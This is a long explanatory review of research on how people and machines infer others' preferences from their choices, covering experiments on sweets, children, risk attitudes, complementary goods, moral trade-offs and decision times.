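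Jern and colleagues listed ten cues and used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted people's rankings. For sweets, even all ten cues with fitted weights could not beat the unfitted inverse model, but for shocks, two were enough to do so. When they tested predictions on choices left out of the fitting, the cue model's average correlation was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. A fitting method that favours fewer cues and smaller weights raised the cue model's correlations to 0.85 and 0.88. So the inverse model is clearly better for sweets, but the two perform about equally well for shocks.

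The results for individuals are similar. For 13 of the 41 people who ranked sweets and remained in the analysis, no combination of the ten cues beat the inverse model. For 21 of the 39 who ranked shocks, a single cue was enough, though not the same cue for everyone. In 2011 the researchers also tested a model that sorts choices by the most important cue and uses the next one only to break ties. For most people who ranked sweets, this model again needed at least four cues. The researchers called the cue approach psychologically implausible in that paper, but in 2017 they wrote only that their analyses showed its limitations, which seems fairer given the results for shocks.

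The inverse model has the advantage when cues conflict. In 1974 the psychologist Newtson asked people to judge two students who had each agreed to babysit for a professor on a Friday night. The students differed in how many reasons they had for babysitting and in how much they gave up by not going to the beach or working in the library. In one pair, the first student had more possible reasons, which weakens the evidence that he wanted to ingratiate himself, but he also gave up more, which strengthens it. Newtson's principles did not determine which cue should outweigh the other. People judged the student with fewer reasons to be more ingratiating, and Newtson could not explain why.

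Jern and colleagues repeated this with sweets and 160 people online. In the conflicting pair, Lee takes a bag containing X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, and Rachel takes a bag containing only X over two other bags of one sweet each. People again judged that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts. The first and last rows of the earlier table show the same pattern with one rejected bag. Choosing a over c gives 0.69, but choosing a and b over c and d gives 0.66. Even if Lee loves X, he may dislike A or prefer the sweets in another bag, so loving X predicts his choice less reliably than it predicts Rachel's.

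Average judgements differed in the direction the model predicted in all eight pairs tested, but the sizes of the differences between pairs were too uncertain to compare. The experiment therefore tests only which choice people find more informative, not how much more. Newtson's principles also correctly predict the results for most of the pairs.

The same formula also predicts what people infer when the items are unpleasant, whereas a cue model needs new weights. In *Decision factors that support preference learning* (2011), Jern and Kemp showed 320 people eight similar pairs involving shocks. The model predicted that the answer should reverse in six of the pairs. Four of the eight results were statistically significant, and three of the other four went in the predicted direction. These results support the model less strongly than the results for sweets do. Jern and Kemp suggest that people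 may have little experience of choosing between shocks, and that chores would be easier to reason about.

Cues, however, can explain judgements that have nothing to do with the agent's reward. According to the inverse model, a choice gives no information about the agent's reward for X if there is only one bag or if every bag contains X. But people ranked the choices with only one bag lower, at about 4 to 6 on average, compared with 10 to 12 when every bag contained X. They may have noticed that the agent had no choice and put those cards at the bottom. This suggests that at least some people used a cue along with whatever other method they used.

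In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues asked whether people expect others always to take the best option. If they do, they should learn nothing new from seeing someone repeat a choice. But the 30 participants thought repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference. They seem to allow for some randomness in others' choices, as softmax does. The first two experiments could not have shown this, because a model in which people always take the best option makes almost the same predictions for those experiments as the softmax model.

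Matching people's rankings doesn't show how people produced them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave the same 47 choices to language models, whose inferences correlated closely with people's. But *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that when someone chose 28 units of one currency over 26 of another, one such model, ChatGPT-4o, inferred a preference for the first currency every time, though the larger amount could have explained the choice.

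### Testing the sum itself

Every version of the inverse model in the table above adds up the values of the items in a bag, so comparing these versions can't show whether people do the same. A more useful comparison comes from the Newtson replication, where one person takes X over a single bag of three other sweets and another takes X over three bags holding one of those sweets each. Both turn down the same three sweets, but participants judged that the first person liked X more.

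With the values from the worked example, adding up the sweets gives a probability of 0.83 that the first person loves X and 0.81 that the second does. If a bag were worth only as much as its best sweet, the first figure would fall to 0.77 and the second would stay the same, reversing the order. The 47 rankings match the order from adding up the sweets when the agent turns down three or four. When the agent turns down two, people ranked the single bag and the separate bags almost equally, at 37.8 and 37.7, although the model predicts a clear gap.

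People seem to treat a bag of several sweets as more attractive than any one of them. But they would make the same judgement if each extra sweet added less appeal than the one before.

These experiments also can't show whether people would notice that two items are worth more, or less, together than apart. Nothing suggests that the sweets interact, so an observer who could allow for interactions would give the same rankings as one who couldn't. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a Blu-ray disc and a player are each worth little without the other. If someone takes a disc, a player and X, the choice is weaker evidence that they like X than if the other two items were unrelated.

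Softmax causes a separate problem when options resemble each other. If a commuter drives when she could have taken a red bus or an otherwise identical blue one, the model infers a stronger liking for driving than if there had been only one bus. Jern and colleagues suggest that the probit version could avoid this mistake because it can treat the two buses as related. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) builds on this work to develop a theory of whom people learn from, and describes the approach as validated in adults. The evidence supports inverting a choice model much more strongly than it supports simple addition as the rule for combining items.

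### What children infer

Psychologists first applied the model to children. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2008) used it to explain how two- to four-year-olds use statistics to infer preferences, and *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) extended it to several more experiments.

In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. Discs made up all of the toys for some children, half for others and 18 per cent for the rest. The children were then offered a disc, another toy from the box and an unfamiliar toy, and chose the one they thought the squirrel liked. Over two rounds, they picked the puppet's toy an average of 0.96 times when all the toys were discs, 1.29 times when half were and 1.67 times when 18 per cent were.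 A puppet with no preference would take five discs in a row about one time in 32 if half the toys were discs, and about one time in 5,300 if 18 per cent were, so the evidence of a preference is strongest when discs are rare. The model's predictions were close to the children's averages.

The model's prediction was slightly off when the box held only discs. The puppet had nothing else to take, so its choices should have been uninformative, but the children still picked the disc somewhat more often than chance. The difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the puppet could have taken nothing, and adding that option to the model improved the fit.

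Children also judge how strong a preference is. In another experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had chosen B more often in total, 86 per cent of the four-year-olds said that it preferred A. The model predicts this judgement, because consistent choices are better evidence of a strong preference than frequent ones.

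The theory may also explain how children learn that tastes differ. In one experiment, an adult showed that she liked raw broccoli and disliked crackers, then asked the child for some food. Only one in eight of the 14-month-olds gave her broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds. In simulations, a learner who has seen few choices does well to assume that everyone likes the same things, because this simpler assumption explains the data almost as well as separate preferences for each person. As the learner sees more choices, small but regular differences between family members make separate preferences the better explanation. Lucas and colleagues made up the family's preferences and meals, so the simulations show only that experience could produce this change in children.

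These experiments test the inversion better than they test the sum. In the squirrel experiment and the one with repeated choices, the model gave each kind of toy a single feature, so it had no features to add together. However, a model in which agents discard options one attribute at a time did worse across the experiments.

*Will she give you two cookies for one chocolate* (2020) comes closer to testing a trade-off. In three studies, 314 children aged 5 to 10 predicted whether someone would accept a trade that left her with fewer items. They expected her to accept if she preferred what she was getting, but not if she liked both things equally. A weighted sum predicts this, since one chocolate worth 3 is better than two cookies worth 1 each.

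### Predicting the next choice

An observer who has learned what someone wants should be able to predict choices by that person that the observer has not seen. Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, tested this with 32 invented films. Each was positive or negative in tone, historical or futuristic, and a romance or an action film. Observers watched someone make pairwise choices among 16 of the films and then predicted that person's choices among the other 16.

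Fifty observers correctly predicted 77 per cent of the choices made by a program that followed a weighted sum of these three features without error. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Labels helped the observers by naming the features of each film. An observer who had worked out the program's weights exactly could have predicted almost all of its choices.

When 49 people each predicted a real person's choices, accuracy fell to 57 per cent. The additive model, trained on the same observations, was 59 per cent accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Observers and the model tended to be more accurate for the same choosers, although the correlation was only 0.36. These results fit the idea that observers learn something like weights, but the test is weak because the model was barely better than guessing.

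People's choices were also hard to predict. Even after learning from a person's earlier choices, the model predicted only 61 per cent of their later ones. People may not have had stable tastes in films they had only just heard of, or they may have cared about something other than the three features. Vélez and colleagues point out that one person may choose films by their reviews and another by their cast, so an observer has to work out which features matter to someone before learning how much.

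Outside the laboratory, observers can often also see how quickly someone chooses. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, note that a choice shows which option someone prefers but gives little information about how strongly, whereas a quick decision suggests a strong preference. Vélez and colleagues' observers saw which film the person picked, and the people ranking cards saw which bag was picked, but neither the model nor the cards included any hesitation before the choice.

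Some observers seem to have used their own tastes instead. Vélez and colleagues fitted a model that mixed each observer's preferences with those of the person the observer had watched. Many observers relied entirely on what they had seen, and a smaller group relied entirely on their own preferences. For seven of the 49 observers, a mixture predicted their answers better than either source alone. When the observer and the person watched had similar tastes, the researchers could not tell whose preferences the observer was using.

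## Do people allow for rewards that are not linear in their features?

The friend on her walk to the café may have tastes that are not a weighted sum of the obvious features, such as the number of cups of coffee or their temperature. Her reward for cups may be curved, with each extra cup adding less than the one before. Coffee and milk may interact, so that she wants coffee only if she can have milk in it. Temperature may have an ideal value, so that she likes her coffee neither scalding nor lukewarm.

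The experiments with sweets could not show whether observers allow for such tastes. Researchers have run few direct tests since, mostly of curvature and interaction. No study seems to have directly tested whether people infer someone else's ideal value.

### What weights cannot do

Suppose the friend prefers coffee at 60 degrees to coffee at 40 or 80. No single weight w on temperature can represent this preference. The three cups are worth 40w, 60w and 80w, so a positive weight makes the hottest cup best, a negative weight makes the coldest best, and a weight of zero makes all three equal.

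For a similar reason, a weighted sum cannot represent diminishing returns. It makes two coffees worth exactly half as much as four, but someone who tires of coffee gets more than half of the enjoyment from the first two.

A linear reward can't represent interactions between features, as in the coffee and sugar example. If coffee alone and milk alone are each worth nothing to her, both weights are zero, so the total for coffee with milk is also zero, even if she likes the combination.

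An observer who only wants to predict her choices can partly work around this. Suppose the observer sets both weights to 1 and assumes that going out subtracts 1.5 from her reward. Going out for coffee alone or milk alone is then worth −0.5, and going out for both is worth 0.5. The observer correctly predicts that she will go only if she can have both, even though the assumed rewards for each item alone are wrong.

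That trick doesn't work for someone who wants exactly one of two things. For example, a patient might need one of two painkillers that are dangerous together. Taking the first drug is better than taking nothing, so its weight, w1, must be above zero, and the same is true of the second drug's weight, w2. Taking both is then worth w1 + w2, which is more than either alone, so the weighted sum ranks the dangerous combination first. Adding a constant or passing the total through an increasing function doesn't help, because neither changes the order of the options.

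Adding a feature for the combination, like the one for sweetened coffee, solves the problem. With a weight of 1 on each drug and −5 on the combination, the total reward is 0 for neither drug, 1 for one drug alone and −3 for both.

### Enough features make any reward linear

We can make any Markov reward linear in this way if the number of possible transitions is finite. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) attaches a reward to each transition, which consists of a state, the action taken there, and the next state. Suppose every transition has its own feature, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise. If each feature's weight is the reward of its transition, the weighted sum reproduces the reward function exactly, including any curvature, interactions and ideal values.

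The drawback is that what the observer learns about one situation no longer applies to another. Suppose a meal is one of ten drinks with one of ten snacks. With a weight for each drink and each snack, the observer has 20 numbers to learn, and learning how much the friend likes tea helps predict how much she likes it with any snack. With a feature for each meal, there are 100 numbers, and learning that she likes tea with toast doesn't help predict whether she likes tea with cake. The gap grows quickly with the number of properties, since thirty yes-or-no properties need only 30 weights but have more than a billion combinations.

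An observer with a separate feature for everything could never predict what the friend will do in a new situation. One extra feature for "coffee with milk" adds little complexity and still applies in every café. An account of human observers therefore has to specify how widely they apply each feature. As with the parcel, it may also have to include more in the state, such as how many coffees the friend has already had.

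### Expecting someone to want variety

In *Have your cake, and your asparagus, too*, Ahl and Dunham asked 79 children aged 3 to 6 about a puppet that rated two foods "super yummy". Each child loved one of the foods, such as apples, and hated the other, such as green beans. The children predicted how happy the puppet would be with four pieces of the first food, four pieces of the second, or two of each, and which of these it would choose.

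A weighted sum of the pieces can't make the mixture best. If an apple piece is worth a and a bean piece is worth b, the mixture is worth 2a + 2b, which is the average of 4a and 4b. Five- and six-year-olds nevertheless expected the puppet to be happier with the mixture and to choose it, so they attributed to it a reward that isn't linear in the amounts of the two foods.

Diminishing returns would explain the children's answers. People and other animals enjoy a food less when they have just eaten a lot of it, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. But the children may instead have thought that the puppet liked variety for its own sake, which an observer could represent with one more feature. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

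Three- and four-year-olds did not reliably expect the puppet to prefer the mixture. This is poor evidence that they assume linear rewards, because they also had to accept that the puppet loved a food they hated, which young children find difficult. Ahl and Dunham describe an earlier study by Echelbarger and Gelman that used unfamiliar objects, which avoided this problem. When four- and five-year-olds in that study picked two objects for someone else, they generally picked two different kinds.

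### Attitudes to risk

Curvature also affects how people gamble. Suppose someone can have 20 yuan for certain or an even chance of 40 yuan. If reward is proportional to money, the two options have the same expected reward whatever the weight on money, so a weighted sum can't explain why someone would always take the certain 20. A common alternative raises the amount of money to a power:

U = p × r^α

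Here p is the chance of winning and r is the amount. If α is 1, the person is indifferent to risk. If α is below 1, each extra yuan adds less than the last, so the person is cautious. With α at 0.68, the certain 20 yuan is worth 7.67 and the gamble 6.14, so the person takes the certain amount. With α at 1.87, the values are 271 and 495, so the person gambles.

Observers can learn something about another person's attitude to risk. In *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences*, Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues (2016) had participants choose between a certain $10 and a gamble, watch another player make similar choices, and predict what that player would do. According to Caltech, where the researchers worked, the study had 24 participants and the other player was an algorithm. The participants never saw how a gamble turned out, so they could learn only about the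 player. They predicted the player's choices successfully, and learned faster when the player's attitude to risk resembled their own.

Observers also became more willing to gamble after watching a player who took risks. Because their own tastes moved closer to the player's during the experiment, it is harder to tell whether they were predicting the player's choices from what they had seen or from those tastes.

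*Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used the power formula to simulate the players. Forty participants watched a cautious player with α at 0.68, who gambled about a quarter of the time, and a daring one with α at 1.87, who gambled about three quarters of the time. The participants' predictions became more accurate as they watched. In a replication, another 61 people saw choices that real people had made. But the researchers excluded anyone whose predictions were no better than chance for either player, so we can't tell from this experiment how common this ability is.

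The participants also didn't need to attribute a curve to the players. In the first experiment, they made predictions only for choices where the gamble's expected value equalled the certain amount. An observer who had noticed only that one player usually gambled and the other usually didn't would have predicted these choices well. A better test would be to ask observers how the same player would respond to larger prizes or longer odds.

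*People's perception of others' risk preferences* (Liu, Ullman and McCoy, 2019) did vary the prizes and odds, but its participants predicted an average person's choices without having watched anyone choose. The 172 adults compared a certain $100 with each of 40 lotteries. They rated their own preference and predicted the average player's on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the $100) to 5 (strongly prefer the lottery). Two of the lotteries had an expected value of exactly $100.

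| Lottery | Own preference | Prediction for others |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $200 | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| One chance in ten of $1,000 | 1.67 | 2.05 |

If people assumed that others value money in proportion to its amount, they should have predicted 3 for both lotteries. Their predictions were close to 3 for the even chance, but they expected others to prefer the certain $100 to the long shot. A slight curve in the assumed utility of money could produce both results. If α is 0.9, the even chance is worth 93 per cent as much as the certain $100, and the long shot only 79 per cent.

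The participants also reasoned in the other direction. When told that other players found the certain $100 and an even-chance lottery equally good, they guessed on average that the lottery's prize was $210. They said the prize would have to be $267 for the two options to seem equally good to themselves. However, participants differed widely. In the first task, 47 per cent predicted that others would be more willing to take risks than they were themselves, and 14 per cent predicted the opposite.

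Liu and colleagues point out that people also weigh probabilities unevenly, so caution about gambles doesn't have to come from a curved relationship between money and its value. They cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that a curve that bends enough to explain caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. An observer might therefore expect someone to avoid a gamble without assuming anything about how much that person values each extra dollar.

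### Goods that go together

Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum tested interaction most directly, in *Learning Structured Preferences*. They gave 480 adults short stories in which someone chooses between two bundles of goods and then faces a second choice. In one story, John picks a holiday with 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over one with 4 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise. A year later he can have 5 days of each, or 8 on the beach and 2 on a cruise, at the same price. Participants said which he should take.

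The researchers compared three formulas from economics for the worth of A units of one good and B of another. Each has a single parameter α between 0 and 1, which here describes how the two goods combine and has nothing to do with risk:

- Substitutes: αA + (1 − α)B
- Complements: the smaller of αA and (1 − α)B
- Cobb-Douglas: A^α × B^(1−α)

The formula for substitutes is a weighted sum, which suits goods like two brands of cherry soda. The formula for complements suits bicycle wheels and frames, since extra wheels are useless without another frame. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, each extra unit of one good still helps, but by less and less unless the other good increases too. The researchers expected this formula to suit holidays like John's.

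The observer in their model starts with a formula that fits the story, infers α from the first choice, and then predicts the second. They also tested two rules of thumb that need no formula: taking the bundle with more of the preferred good, and matching the ratio of goods in the bundle the person chose first. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and participants' answers, averaged over the stories of each type.

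| Method | Substitutes stories | Complements stories | Cobb-Douglas stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Complements formula | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Cobb-Douglas formula | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| More of the preferred good | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Match the first ratio | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

People clearly treated wheels and frames differently from two brands of soda, even though the numbers in the bundles were the same across the stories, so a single weighted sum over the two goods can't explain the difference. But participants did not seem to distinguish goods with diminishing returns from simple substitutes, since the weighted sum fitted the Cobb-Douglas stories about as well as the Cobb-Douglas formula did.

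Three such stories aren't strong evidence that people ignore diminishing returns. John's second choice shows how hard it can be to tell the formulas apart. Suppose he always takes his best option, and the observer starts with the researchers' prior, which favours middling values of α. Given John's first choice, the probability that he will take five days of each is about two thirds under the weighted sum, 93 per cent under Cobb-Douglas and 100 per cent under the complements formula. This is the most likely choice under all three, so only the strength of people's answers can separate them.

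The rules of thumb did about as well as the formulas. Bergen and colleagues argue that the formulas better captured how strongly people favoured one bundle over the other. They suggest testing bundles of different sizes, where the formulas generally rank the bigger bundle higher and the rules of thumb may not.

Participants also already knew that a bicycle needs two wheels and a frame, so they didn't have to learn from John's behaviour that the goods interact. And because they were asked what he *should* take, they may have been giving advice as much as predicting his choice. The experiment shows that people use what they know about goods when they reason about someone's choices, but not whether they could discover an unfamiliar interaction, such as someone liking two foods only together, just by watching what that person picks.

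### How machines learn non-linear rewards

Engineers have several ways to move beyond a fixed list of weighted features. Boosting starts with a simple reward function and repeatedly adds a feature that corrects some of its remaining errors. A neural network can learn its own features from raw descriptions of the state, but it usually needs far more data. A person can also teach a robot a missing feature, for example by moving its arm from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot can then learn what "close to the laptop" means before it learns how much closeness matters.

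A Gaussian process doesn't require the designer to choose a formula for the reward. It typically assumes that similar options have similar rewards, and it measures the uncertainty of its estimates for options unlike those in its data. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents five Gaussian process models for learning from comparisons between objects, each suited to different situations.

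A more flexible learner isn't always a better one. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared three kinds of reward function in a master's thesis. The first has only weights, and includes each feature in both an ordinary and a negated form so that a learner can favour either high or low values. The second also has an ideal value for each feature:

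R = Σ weight × exp(−|ideal value − actual value|)

A feature contributes its full weight at the ideal value, 37 per cent of that weight one unit away and 14 per cent two units away. If the learner already knew the ideal values, the reward would be an ordinary weighted sum of closeness scores. The third kind, called a grid, replaces the unknown ideal with three fixed candidates (the lowest, middle and highest values) and learns a weight for each. This makes it linear, but it needs three weights for every feature.

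In one simulation, a program learned from a simulated teacher how to arrange toppings on a pizza. It could ask for a demonstration, a correction, a verdict of good or bad, or a preference between two pizzas, and it chose whichever it expected to be most informative. The table gives the average similarity between the program's pizza and the teacher's ideal after 20 questions, with six features and ten sessions for each pairing. The best scores are close to 1.

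| Teacher's reward | Learner with weights only | Learner with weights and ideals | Learner with grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.630 |
| Weights and ideals | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.803 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.999 |

Callaghan concludes that a learner typically does best when its reward function has the same form as its teacher's. The results support this for two of the three teachers. The exception was the teacher with ideal values, with whom the learner that had only weights did slightly better than the matching learner, though scores varied too much between sessions for the difference to be meaningful. When the teachers gave only demonstrations, the matching learner did best with all three.

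The learner with only weights may have done so well because the features of a pizza constrain each other. More toppings cover more of the surface but leave less space between them, so a learner that gives positive weight to both coverage and spacing can favor a middling number of toppings without representing an ideal number. The same could happen with human observers. Someone who predicts that a driver will go neither too fast nor too slow may think the driver has an ideal speed, or is trading time against safety.

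In a second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, all three learners did well when there were only three features. With six, they differed mainly in how quickly and consistently they learned.

Callaghan then had eleven people, with an average age of about 24, teach both tasks to the learner with weights only and the learner with weights and ideal values. Each session had ten questions. Both learners learned the pizza task well. In the landing task, the learner with ideal values did better, and the learner with weights only got worse as the session went on.

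These results don't show that people's own rewards contain ideal values. Callaghan chose the pizza that participants had to teach, and picked one that the features could describe, so the pizza task didn't test participants' own tastes. In the landing task, the program chose from 2,200 stored trajectories because computing new ones took minutes, and learning was also worse in simulations that used the same store. Callaghan also measured every learner's success using the closeness scores from the ideal-value formula, which may have favoured the learner that used them.

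The participants' impressions did not match the measurements either. Eight of the eleven at least somewhat agreed that the learner with only weights had learned the pizza task, compared with six for the learner with ideal values.

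## How else can people represent the trade-offs another person makes?

In a weighted sum, enough of one good always makes up for the loss of another. But people often say things like "safety comes first" or "I wouldn't live above a bar at any price". An observer who takes such statements literally needs another way to represent what the person wants.

### Choosing a flat

Suppose a friend has to choose one of three flats.

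| Flat | Monthly rent | Walk to work | Safety out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,300 | 20 minutes | 8 |
| B | $1,100 | 20 minutes | 7 |
| C | $600 | 10 minutes | 3 |

Her choice depends on the rule she follows.

| Rule | How she chooses | Flat she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Subtracts 1 point for each $100 of rent and each ten minutes of walking, and adds 1 for each point of safety | C |
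| Strict priority order | Takes the safest flat, and uses rent and then distance only to break ties | A |
| Minimum thresholds | Takes the first flat she sees with safety of at least 5, rent of at most $1,400 and a walk of at most 30 minutes | A or B |
| Hard limit | Rules out any flat with safety below 5, then uses the weighted sum | B |

Thresholds and hard limits are easy to confuse. She doesn't care how far a flat exceeds a threshold, but once a flat meets a hard limit on safety, she still weighs any extra safety against rent.

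An observer could tell the rules apart by changing the offers. If C's rent falls to zero, C becomes even more attractive under the weighted sum, but the other three rules still exclude it. If A's rent rises to $1,400, she still takes A under the priority order. Under the thresholds, her choice between A and B depends only on which she sees first.

When her choice affects someone else, people can also represent how much she values that person's welfare relative to her own. Suppose she will share the flat with Sam and counts his welfare half as much as her own. She will then walk up to ten minutes further to save him twenty. This is also a weighted sum, but with the added constraint that the same exchange rate should apply to rent, noise and everything else that affects them both.

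### Can steep weights imitate a priority order?

If the friend takes A, an observer can still explain her choice with a weighted sum by giving safety more weight. With the other weights unchanged, she takes C if a point of safety is worth less than 1.5 to her, B if between 1.5 and 2, and A if more than 2. So no single choice among these flats can rule out a weighted sum.

Weights can even reproduce the priority order exactly. Suppose safety is rated in whole points, rents run from $500 to $2,000 in steps of $10, and no walk is longer than an hour. Suppose also that ten minutes of walking has a weight of 1, $100 of rent a weight of 61, and a point of safety a weight of 922. Saving $10 in rent then counts for 6.1, more than the largest possible difference in walking, which counts for 6. The largest possible differences in rent and walking together count for 921, less than one point of safety,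 so these weights always lead to the same choice of flat as the priority order.

Weights can imitate a strict priority order only because there is a smallest possible difference in safety. If safety could differ by any fraction of a point, some difference would be small enough for cheaper rent to outweigh, however large the weight on safety. The observer should look for a choice between a tiny gain in safety and a huge saving in rent. If the friend repeatedly takes the saving, she doesn't have a strict priority order. If she refuses it, the observer learns only that her weight on safety is above some figure. Refusals can still make a priority order more plausible to an observer who thinks that weights like 1, 61 and 922 are unlikely.

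Behaviour can reveal a hard limit more easily. If she takes B over A, a point of safety is worth less than $200 a month to her. If she also takes B over C when C is free, four points of safety are worth more than $1,100 a month to her, or over $275 each. No single weight on safety fits both choices, so they rule out a constant rate of exchange. They don't rule out every weighted sum, because the observer could add a feature for "safety below 5" with a large penalty, as with sweetened coffee.

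### How much someone values you

Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, tested whether people represent others as having an exchange rate between their own welfare and someone else's. They call this rate the welfare trade-off ratio (WTR):

U = own payoff + WTR × other person's payoff

Suppose Alice can take $12 or let Bob have $31. If she makes no mistakes, she lets Bob have the $31 only when her ratio towards him is above 12/31, or about 0.39. The model allows for mistakes by assuming that she perceives the ratio of the payoffs imprecisely.

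Participants saw an imaginary acquaintance make two such choices, with the participant as the other person, and then predicted the acquaintance's decisions in five more. They did this for ten acquaintances, five who gave both times and five who took both times. No real money changed hands, and participants knew a computer had generated the choices.

Each of the five acquaintances who gave went without a total of $14. Four of them provided a total of $125, and the fifth provided $123 because of an addition error. Each of the five who took gained a total of $60 and cost the participant $35. An observer who only added up gains and losses would therefore have hardly any reason to distinguish between acquaintances within each group. For four of the acquaintances, the table shows the more informative of their two choices, what it implies if they made no mistakes, and the ratio that the Bayesian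 model inferred from both choices.

| More informative choice | What it implies | Inferred ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up $29 so the participant got $29 | Ratio above 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Gave up $5 so the participant got $35 | Ratio above 0.14 | 1.04 |
| Took $50 instead of giving $29 | Ratio below 1.72 | 0.36 |
| Took $1 instead of giving $35 | Ratio below 0.03 | −0.49 |

A negative ratio means someone would give something up to make the participant worse off. The second person's estimate is far above 0.14 because the model starts with a prior centred on 0.55, which the researchers estimated from people's expectations about acquaintances.

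The model's predictions correlated at 0.978 with the average answers of 63 people online and at 0.988 with those of 67 students. The inferred ratios also predicted people's answers among acquaintances who gave or took the same totals, so people weren't just adding up dollars. People were angrier at acquaintances with lower inferred ratios, even when the losses were equal. The evidence for a similar link with gratitude was weak, perhaps because more than half of the gratitude ratings for generous acquaintances were at the top of the scale.

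However, the experiment hardly tests whether people think in ratios. The informative choice always involved about $30 for the participant, and every prediction involved exactly $30. A participant who remembered only that "she gave up $12 when I stood to get about $30" could have made sensible predictions without computing a ratio. A better test would have participants predict what the same person would give up when they stand to gain $3 or $3,000.

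People's own choices show some of the consistency that a ratio implies. *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (2023) reports that people in several societies made consistent hypothetical choices between their own welfare and other people's. But Quillien and colleagues point out that people may be more generous when someone is watching, and an observer who represents each person with a single ratio would miss this.

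### Trade-offs that people condemn

Some values seem to have no exchange rate with other goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that people must not even compare it with ordinary goods. Unlike a hard limit, which only rules out certain choices, a sacred value also rules out thinking about them.

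In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on better equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. In other versions, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought. The table shows people's average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

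| Robert's decision | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the money for other hospital needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose between the two boys | 4.4 | 3.2 |

In "The Psychology of the Unthinkable" (Tetlock et al., 2000), participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a boy named Johnny or spend the money on other hospital needs. When Robert saved Johnny, participants judged him more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time than if he had decided quickly. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, they judged him less harshly if he took a long time. A theory in which observers look only at what Robert chose can't explain either result.

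Observers also disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, members of student political groups judged whether people should be allowed to buy and sell things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded. So an observer may be outraged by a trade-off that the person making it doesn't consider taboo.

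These experiments asked people to judge decisions, not predict them. Someone can think that Robert should never put a price on a child's life and still expect him to do so. Tetlock and colleagues similarly note that a community's choices may contradict its claim that a value is infinitely important. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept trade-offs involving such values when someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. An observer who assumed that people never cross the limits they declare would therefore make some wrong predictions.

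People also make compromises between moral values. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) studied dilemmas in which satisfying one value means neglecting another. They used a consistency test from economics, which roughly checks that someone who chooses A over B and B over C doesn't also choose C over A. According to UC Santa Barbara, where one of the researchers works, the best explanation for judgements that pass this test is that the mind is maximizing a "rightness function".

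A person can pass the test even if that function isn't a weighted sum. Someone with a strict priority order could pass, but would give up any amount of the second value for a little more of the first. A weighted sum can't make a compromise the best option either, as with the puppet's two foods, because its rate of exchange is fixed. A consistent preference for compromise therefore suggests diminishing returns.

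### What hesitation reveals

The results about Robert suggest that observers consider how long a decision takes. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) explains such inferences using the drift diffusion model. In this model, someone choosing between two options collects noisy evidence about which is better, and decides when the evidence for one is strong enough. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to this model to infer the strength of the preference from the choice and the time it took.

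In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (no preference) to 50 (strongest). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points, so a nine-second choice scored about 17 points lower than a three-second one. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the highest rating.

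People can also use decision times to predict a choice they have not seen. Suppose our friend chooses flat A over C in three seconds but takes nine to choose A over B. The choices alone show only that A is her favourite. But the hesitation suggests that she likes B almost as much as A, so she would probably choose B over C. Participants made such predictions in a second experiment. In later experiments, they also considered whether the person was being cautious or careless, since a careless person's quick choice is weaker evidence of a strong preference.

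Decision time might help an observer tell a priority order from a weighted sum. If our friend compares safety first and stops there, lowering the rent of C should not make her slower to reject it. If she adds up points, she should hesitate more as the totals get closer. With very steep weights, though, the totals would stay so far apart that she would hardly slow down.

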